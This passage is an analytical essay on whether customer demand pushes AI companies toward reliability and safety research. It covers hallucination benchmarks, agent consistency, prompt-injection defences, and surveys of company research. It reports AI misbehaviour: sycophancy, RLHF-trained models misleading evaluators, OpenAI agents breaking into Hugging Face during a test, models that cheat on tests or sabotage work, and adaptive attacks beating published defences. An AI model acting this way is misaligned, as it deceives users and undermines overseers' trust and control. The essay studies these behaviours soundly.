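| Week beginning | All usage (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

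The four companies still sold almost three times as many tokens in July as in January, so the table does not show a mass departure of their customers. Their share of spending also fell less than their share of tokens. If their models still cost six times as much as the rest, 23% of the tokens would account for about 64% of spending. But most of the new usage went elsewhere, and price is an obvious reason. Taboga cites reports that the start-up Lindy saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

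The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was a small test of whether buyers avoid a known fault. Its developer, Moonshot AI, acknowledged that the model could be too proactive when instructions were ambiguous and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Within days, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions. Some customers may not have read the warning, and others may have decided that a model close to the best available was worth the trouble.

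Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies are more demanding than other buyers. Taboga argues that many of them care less about extra capability than about documented data handling, audits and a supplier they can hold to a contract. They pay for assurance, but a vendor can provide some of it through legal work and insurance, without making the product more reliable. A promise to compensate customers for errors gives the vendor a reason to fund research on reducing those errors only if the expected payments exceed the cost of the research.

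### Did safety win in self-driving cars?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main example of safety and commercial success going together. Waymo expanded cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and had the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla had also been aggressive, and critics often accused it of using customers as test subjects, but it was not yet clear whether it would succeed commercially. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes.

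Customers had little to do with the end of Cruise's robotaxi business. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

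The regulator acted before passengers could gradually abandon Cruise. General Motors made a commercial decision when it refused to keep paying for the recovery, but it did so as an investor. The injured woman was not a customer either. Uber's case is similar. After the fatal crash of 2018, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and in 2020 Uber sold the unit that ran them to the self-driving company Aurora. The unit was still largely developing its technology and had few passengers to lose.

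Narayanan and Kapoor give regulation a "small but helpful role", yet they also say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. The second statement seems closer to the truth. California's rules were light until the accident, but the state could shut down Cruise's whole business at once. If the state had lacked that power, Cruise might have apologised, changed its software and kept its passengers.

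Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from that of other advantages. Waymo started early, and Alphabet's money allowed it to be cautious. A company with less money might have needed to show progress sooner, so financial strength could explain both a better safety record and commercial survival.

Later events mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, although it had recalled its software two months earlier because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Tesla began a small paid robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor safety. That August, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and such a late penalty does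 little to discourage a company that values early growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product. Users therefore don't know which company to punish for a teenager's depression or a country's political divisions. Meanwhile, TikTok's success led its competitors to rely more heavily on algorithms that choose what people see.

The two industries also differ in age. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people did not hold carmakers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car. Standards and public expectations took a century to develop, so people may be less angry about an accident with a new AI product than about one with a car today. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some AI products to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

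### When users like the less reliable model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well in standard evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had made the model more prone to flattery.

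The withdrawal shows that public complaints can make a company act within days. But people complained because the flattery was obvious. The user tests, which resemble ordinary consumer choice more closely than complaints do, had favoured the faulty version, so the company might have kept a version that flattered users more subtly.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it promoted as less sycophantic and less prone to hallucination, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users campaigned to get the old model back, often because they missed its warmth, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. The campaigners did not necessarily want more errors, and there may not have been many of them. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many might have liked it,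 because by then most people would have had to pay and select it from a menu.

Controlled experiments avoid this self-selection problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side uncritically or did not. Those who used the flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

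An AI that sounds confident can mislead users, as a flattering one can. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. A vendor that added such warnings would give its customers a better tool but might lose some to a rival whose product sounded more confident.

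Training on people's approval can make errors harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to produce answers people rate highly. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the training, the model was better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems. These results may apply less to companies deciding whether to buy a system, since they can spend weeks on the same judgement.

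### Did customers leave after the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's reported revenue grew in the following months, which suggests that buyers did not strongly punish the behaviour. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026), in The Business Times, put annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), in Axios, put it near $70 billion in late September.

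These reports rest on unnamed sources, and the two figures may not measure revenue in the same way. If the figures are roughly right, they are evidence against a mass departure of customers, but we can't tell from them what revenue would have been without the break-in. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, in early September, so some customers may have left over the break-in while others spent more because of the new model. Most customers also had no direct loss to react to, because the agents attacked an outside company during a test.

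### Buyers who can count errors

A business can reward reliability best when results are easy to check. A retailer can compare a sample of its agent's promises with its refund policy, and a software company can run tests on code that a model wrote. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly used models near the frontier of capability, whereas people used much weaker models for translation and role-play. One possible reason is that bad code often fails visibly, while someone who needs a translation may be unable to read it. But translation may also be easy enough that a cheap model does it well.

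Even expert buyers can misjudge a system before they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation it was partly predicting diagnoses doctors had already made. The failure was discovered because hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis and can compare their records with the alerts.

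People who ask a chatbot whether to apologise to a friend, or about a symptom that later goes away by itself, have no record of whether its answers were right. They have to judge an answer by how clear, confident and sympathetic it sounds, and a provider that trains a model on their ratings will get answers that sound that way. If a retailer then uses the same model to handle refunds, the eagerness to please that consumers rated highly may lead it to make promises that the retailer has to honour.

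## How far has commercial work on reliability got?

In the year to autumn 2026, AI companies sharply reduced how often their best models state falsehoods on one widely used test of factual knowledge. They made less progress in getting agents to do a job equally well every time, or in protecting them from malicious instructions hidden in documents. Many buyers can also protect themselves more cheaply, such as by having staff check the output, which reduces what they will pay for research.

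### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, so the paper is an example of a company studying a fault that its customers complain about.

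Their proof uses the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Suppose the judge takes a test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are random falsehoods. Then:

model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

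Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

A person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the judge does no better than chance, so the formula puts the model's error rate on that birthday close to 100%. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the share of such facts a pretrained model gets wrong should be at least about as large as the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text mentions each capital many times.

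Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. But developers compare and tune their models using benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess therefore never scores worse than "I don't know" and sometimes scores better. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

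### Making it pay to say "I don't know"

A benchmark can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

if it answers. This is positive when p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9.

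The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | −60 |
| Model B | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 25 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B is the better choice whenever a wrong answer costs more than a sixth of what a right answer is worth, as it probably does for most businesses. If a right answer saves a retailer $5 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $40, the penalty for a wrong answer is 8 points and t is about 0.89. The retailer would then lose $1,300 per 100 questions with model A and $125 with model B. It should use neither until one of them abstains more often or gets more answers right.

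*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the same reversal. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

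They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The table shows the percentage of SimpleQA questions each model got right and wrong. The percentages wrong are derived from the published scores.

| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
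| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The method cut errors by about two-thirds in three of the models and by a third in the fourth. It also made all four less accurate, and it takes three calls to the model instead of one. A company that adopted it would spend more and fall in any ranking based on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues say this trade-off "impedes adoption" of fixes for hallucination. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes research in which improving safety reduced accuracy.

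The trade-off disappeared when Kalai and colleagues told the models how each answer would be scored. The method then improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. At zero penalty, where abstaining earns nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. But without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. Telling a model the penalty for mistakes is therefore not enough to make it suitably cautious.

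Published rankings that reward guessing are a problem for the market argument even if buyers dislike errors. A retailer that can't test every model itself may rely on those rankings and end up favoring models that guess. Better rankings could fix this without any change in what buyers want.

### Have hallucination rates fallen?

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience*, a ranking with a penalty for wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. "I don't know" carries no penalty. This is equivalent to setting t, the confidence above which a model should answer, at 0.5, which is lenient for a business that loses far more from an error than it gains from a correct answer.

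Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models at first scored only slightly above zero on its reliability benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had positive scores, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy.

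The published "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, so a rate of 20% does not mean that one answer in five is false. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, and on version 1.1 Gemini 4 Argon achieved 4%. A model that knows little can still get a low rate by refusing almost every question it cannot answer. In September a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

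The leaders on version 1.1 resemble the hypothetical models A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the same answers would give Fable 5.1 a score of about 2 and Carbon about 45.

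Memorising published questions probably doesn't fully explain these gains. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. But the benchmark mainly tests what a model can recall, and a retailer also needs to know whether its agent will follow a refund policy it has been given.

Better measurement may have helped, and the timing is consistent with that. Artificial Analysis included the test in version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of models, so models that guessed carelessly lost points there too. Kalai and colleagues recommended something similar: they wanted the main evaluations to penalise guessing, because companies could ignore a separate hallucination test. In a benchmark of legal work, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.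 But models also became more knowledgeable during this period, so the higher scores do not show how much companies did specifically to reduce guessing.

### Giving the model the right documents

Many business products reduce hallucinations by looking up the answer. When a shopper asks about refunds, the system searches the retailer's documents, adds the relevant passages to the model's instructions and asks it to answer from them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, helps with facts that appeared rarely or never in the training text, such as one shop's refund policy.

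Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they don't regard it as a complete solution. Ordinary scoring still rewards guessing during training when a search finds nothing useful. Search also doesn't prevent reasoning errors. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained all the information needed. DeepSeek-R1, a later model that works through problems step by step, counted letters reliably.

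A business can lose money when its AI system does not follow the company's rules. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. This was against the airline's policy, and the airline refused the refund. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the chatbot neither signalled uncertainty nor had a way to defer to an authoritative source.

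### Does an agent succeed every time?

An agent that usually succeeds at a job can still fail at least once if it repeats the job many times. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k runs succeed is p^k. An agent with a 90% success rate has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Raising that chance to 90% would require a success rate of about 98.7% on each run.

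Real runs are often not independent, because an agent may fail on the same requests every time. The retailer can send those requests to staff, which it couldn't do if the failures were random.

Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan, designed a measure that separates predictable failures from random ones. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and they average this across tasks. Of two agents that each succeed 90% of the time, one that always fails on the same tasks scores 1, and one with a 10% chance of failing on every task scores 0.64. An agent that succeeds on every task half the time scores 0.

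The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, with tasks such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions.

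Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, and by less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The separate measures moved differently:

- Agents still often failed on tasks that they had solved in another run. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.
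- Calibration improved noticeably, meaning that an agent that said it was 80% confident was now more likely to be right about 80% of the time.
- Agents got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. An agent can be well calibrated without this skill. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and 70% of its answers are right, its confidence does not help anyone decide which answers to check.
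- The newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and rule-following improved because companies deliberately trained for them. That would fit the market argument, since a business that deploys a customer-service agent can easily see when the agent breaks a rule. But the same business should also want consistent results, and consistency improved slowly. The three companies' models were also about equally reliable overall, so an unhappy customer could gain little by switching between them, which gives each company less reason to improve.

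Agents could have become more useful since 2024 without the study showing it, because its measures deliberately separate reliability from accuracy. An agent that solves more tasks makes fewer mistakes overall, even if its remaining mistakes are just as hard to predict. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each. Another AI model judged how serious the violations were, and it may have made errors.

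### How long a task can an agent finish reliably?

Time horizons give a more favourable picture of progress. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it has a 50% and an 80% chance of success. METR estimates both from a single fitted curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success.

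The gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be large. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. A buyer who can tolerate one failure in five should therefore give this model much shorter tasks than its headline 50% figure suggests. METR uses a type of curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length, so the two estimates imply a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes. Few businesses would let an agent act alone if it failed one time in ten, though they might accept that rate if they could easily spot and redo the failed tasks.

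The 80% horizon has also grown fast, doubling about every four months by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Agents are therefore failing less often on tasks of a given length. This is compatible with the results of Rabanser and colleagues, because an agent can complete more tasks and still be erratic on those near the limit of its ability.

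According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models of 2026 have reached that limit. The estimates also have wide margins of error, historically about a factor of two in each direction. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old margins.

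A four-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can work unsupervised, and agents are usually much faster than people. The figures come mostly from software and research tasks, so they may be a poor guide to how a refund agent would perform. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

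### Unusual and hostile inputs

Customers' requests are not phrased like a developer's tests, so Rabanser and colleagues had a model reword each task in five ways, for example with typing errors and abbreviations. Separately, they simulated faults, such as timeouts, in a fifth of the agents' tool calls. They also changed the format of dates and the names of data fields.

Most models coped well with the faults and format changes, but many performed worse when only the wording of the request changed. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. This weakness is surprising, since "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription" mean the same thing to a shopper. A retailer could find such failures before buying an agent by testing it on messages from its customers.

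Malicious instructions are harder to handle because an attacker is looking for inputs that work. An agent that reads emails, web pages or invoices may come across text written to make it act against its user. Harm from this still counts as an accident, because only the attacker intended it.

Some defences train the model to treat such text as information and to take instructions only from its user and the company that deployed it. Others are designed on the assumption that this training will sometimes fail. They screen documents before the agent reads them, limit what the agent can do afterwards, or require a person to approve payments and deletions.

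Published success rates for these defences can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and other attempts to make models misbehave. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences came from research papers, so the results do not give a failure rate for the commercial products of 2026, which may combine several layers of protection. But they are a reason for buyers not to take a low failure rate at face value unless the testers adapted their attacks.

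This weakens the market's reward for robustness. Two vendors might both advertise a 1% failure rate, one after testing against determined attackers and the other after trying a fixed list of old attacks. Customers who cannot tell the difference will not pay extra for the better defence, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

### Do companies need research at all?

Buyers want fewer losses from errors, and research is only one way to achieve that. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 20 interviews with teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 practitioners. It found that practitioners made agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than advances in the underlying algorithms. For example, a team might restrict which tools an agent can use or require a person to approve its work.

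The cheapest measure is a disclaimer that the system can make mistakes. It appears under correct and incorrect answers alike, so users can't tell from it which ones to check. It may not protect the company either. Air Canada argued that its customer should have confirmed the chatbot's advice elsewhere, but the tribunal rejected this.

A company can also restrict what the product does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinating entirely by saying "I don't know" to everything else. In 2023 Microsoft took the less drastic step of limiting the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, which had become hostile and professed feelings for users during long ones. This reduced the problem without anyone having to work out why the model behaved that way.

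Human review allows companies to use AI that is too unreliable to act alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers check the code before using it. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable as a customer-service system that acts without approval.

But people do not review everything carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers settled for checks that seemed good enough. They skimmed the agent's work, relied on its plan as a guide to what it had done, and took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. The study treats these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity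 of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Several did not read the agent's stated reasoning closely because it was too long or took too much attention.

Review would cost less if staff could check only the answers most likely to be wrong. That requires the agent to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, a skill that did not improve on GAIA. Research that improved this skill would make each hour of human review more valuable.

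Substitutes also limit what buyers will pay for research. Suppose the retailer loses $8,000 a month from 200 invented refund promises. Its software flags the 5,000 conversations a month in which the agent is about to promise a refund, and staff check each one for 50 cents, or $2,500 in total. If they stop 80% of the invented promises, the remaining ones cost $1,600. The most the retailer would pay for an agent that never invents a rule then falls from $8,000 a month to $4,100, the combined cost of the checks and the remaining errors. If a fixed refund message that costs $300 a month to maintain could prevent all the false promises, the retailer would pay at most $300 a month for such an agent.

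Research has an advantage when many companies have the same problem. A thousand retailers that each spend or lose $4,100 a month would together pay up to $4.1 million a month for a model without the fault, and the provider would need to fix it only once. The advantage grows as agents do more work, because each extra conversation adds to the cost of checking but not to the cost of the research. But if all thousand retailers can use the $300 message, the same fix is worth at most $300,000 a month. Providers therefore have the strongest commercial reason to study faults that are common, expensive to check for and hard to prevent with a simple rule.

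A fixed refund message also leaves the model unchanged. If another company uses the same model to answer questions about insurance claims, the model may invent rules there too, and that company will need its own fixed message or staff to catch them.

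## Which accident research do companies do, and which do they neglect?

Most of the safety research that AI companies publish is on problems whose solutions also improve their products, and little is on dangers that customers have not noticed yet. This largely fits the market argument, but research on some neglected subjects has grown since 2024, and customer demand explains only part of that growth.

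### What three companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in a single category. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. Their review covers somewhat more than accident research, because it includes work on preventing large-scale misuse.

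| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability: working out how a model reasons from its internal numbers | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking: whether systems try to gain money, access or influence | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
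| Safety by design: alternatives to today's methods that might be safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Deliberately built examples of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Safety among many interacting agents | 0 | 0% |

These counts are rough. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the survey, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy wrote that the survey had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. He also thought the human-feedback category included almost any paper about aligning a model after pretraining. Oscar Delaney replied that neither of the survey's searches had found the missing papers. Human feedback therefore probably leads interpretability by less than the table shows.

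Companies also keep some results to themselves. Delaney and colleagues point out that robustness research can help attackers, and that research that makes a model both safer and more capable can help competitors. The most commercially valuable research may therefore be the most undercounted.

### Three reasons to do the research

To predict what companies would work on next, Delaney and colleagues asked what a company gains from each kind of research. The research might improve the company's reputation with customers and potential employees, help it comply with regulation, or make its systems more useful.

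Reputation, regulation and the prospect of new markets all give companies reason to work on robustness. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot threatened users. Regulators may demand strong evidence of reliability before they allow AI into surgery or driverless cars. A robust system can also do higher-stakes work, which opens up new markets. Robustness sometimes lowers a system's best performance by making it more cautious, but Delaney and colleagues expect companies to accept that trade-off often.

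Companies have much less incentive to study power-seeking. Most of the danger lies with future systems, so working on it now does little for a company's reputation. Many ways of gaining power are legal, which makes the behaviour hard to regulate directly, though liability for serious accidents could give companies some incentive. The research could even make products less useful. For example, a retailer that lets an agent manage its supply chain wants it to plan far ahead and pursue its targets persistently, which are the tendencies that worry researchers.

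It is less clear whether customers pay for interpretability. A passage in *The AI people have been right a lot*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that companies would have funded it anyway because customers do not want a black box. Delaney and colleagues doubt that most customers notice progress in interpretability. They think it may be more useful for attracting technical staff or meeting rules that require explainable AI decisions.

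Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers. OpenAI sells to many of the same customers and published far fewer, so customer demand is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic wrote so many. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain its interest. They otherwise left companies' convictions out of their analysis because they could not tell how concern about large-scale risk would affect research priorities.

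### Risks that appear in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied more institutions and included research on products already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six American universities and five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft). They kept the roughly half whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness". They then used an OpenAI language model to filter out most of these, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

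The language model also sorted these papers into eight categories. Companies increasingly focused on testing and on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. Universities wrote most of the influential research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues then searched the generative AI papers for words associated with particular risks and settings. They divided the credit for each paper among institutions according to how many of its authors worked there. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Most of the results are below, with company shares calculated from the published counts:

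| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 13% |

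Strauss and colleagues count hallucinations among the neglected subjects, and companies did write few papers on them, 24 in five years. But companies wrote only 30% of the generative AI papers in the study, so they did relatively more work on accuracy than on anything else in the table. Hallucinations and coding errors directly harm paying customers, who can often ignore misinformation that reaches other people.

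The figures for medicine are harder to interpret. Hospitals pay for software and care about errors, but the sample did not include the companies that build medical products, and universities often run hospitals. The keyword search is also crude. The language model classed only 26% of the medical papers as safety research, and the search would miss any relevant paper that used none of the chosen words.

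None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Research on addiction could cost a company money, since users who cannot stop using a product may be profitable. *Brainrot* (2026) also argues that addiction and the loss of skills get too little attention, and lists corporate incentives among the likely causes, though it says the list rests heavily on its authors' perception.

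Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies with the best records of how people use AI have the least incentive to publish their findings, because evidence of harm could be used against them in court. The companies may study these harms privately, which can still prevent accidents in their own products, but a retailer cannot use private research to compare vendors, and other companies cannot learn from it.

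### Were the 2024 predictions right?

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting deliberately built examples of misalignment, safety among many agents, and safety by design. They expected companies to do somewhat more research on honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

AI companies have published research on deliberately misaligned models, despite an earlier prediction that they would avoid it because it would alarm the public, encourage regulation and give courts evidence that a company knew its products might be unsafe. In March 2025 Anthropic described training a model with a hidden objective and asking teams of researchers to find it. In June OpenAI reported that a model trained to give wrong answers in one narrow field could start to misbehave in others. In November Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to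 sabotage other work.

Customer demand can explain part of this. A coding assistant that rigs a test so that its program appears to work annoys the programmer who pays for it, so research on cheating has commercial value even if the researchers care more about sabotage. A hidden objective that never shows in use does not reduce sales. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic might continue this research against its commercial interests because its staff pioneered it, but that does not explain why OpenAI took it up.

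The prediction of neglect has held up better for safety among many agents. Strauss and colleagues found company research on agent safety notably absent up to March 2025. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed safeguards for markets in which large numbers of agents deal with one another. The Hugging Face break-in gives companies another reason to work on the subject, but the agents involved all belonged to OpenAI. Delaney and colleagues expected neglect mainly because, when agents from several companies cause an accident together, each company can blame the others.

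They expected little company interest in safety by design because it would take years and might mean abandoning deep learning, the method behind today's models. A British government agency had already committed £59 million to one such approach, building AI with mathematical proofs that its risk stays below a set level.

Companies' work on hallucinations fits the prediction about honesty. Companies are also giving more attention to power-seeking, at least in their written commitments. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind added misalignment to its safety framework. Meta promised to publish rules for how its models should behave, including that they accept being shut down and do not seek power by coercion, and to report how well they comply. The Institute notes that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European legal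 deadlines approached, so regulation is a more likely cause than customer demand.

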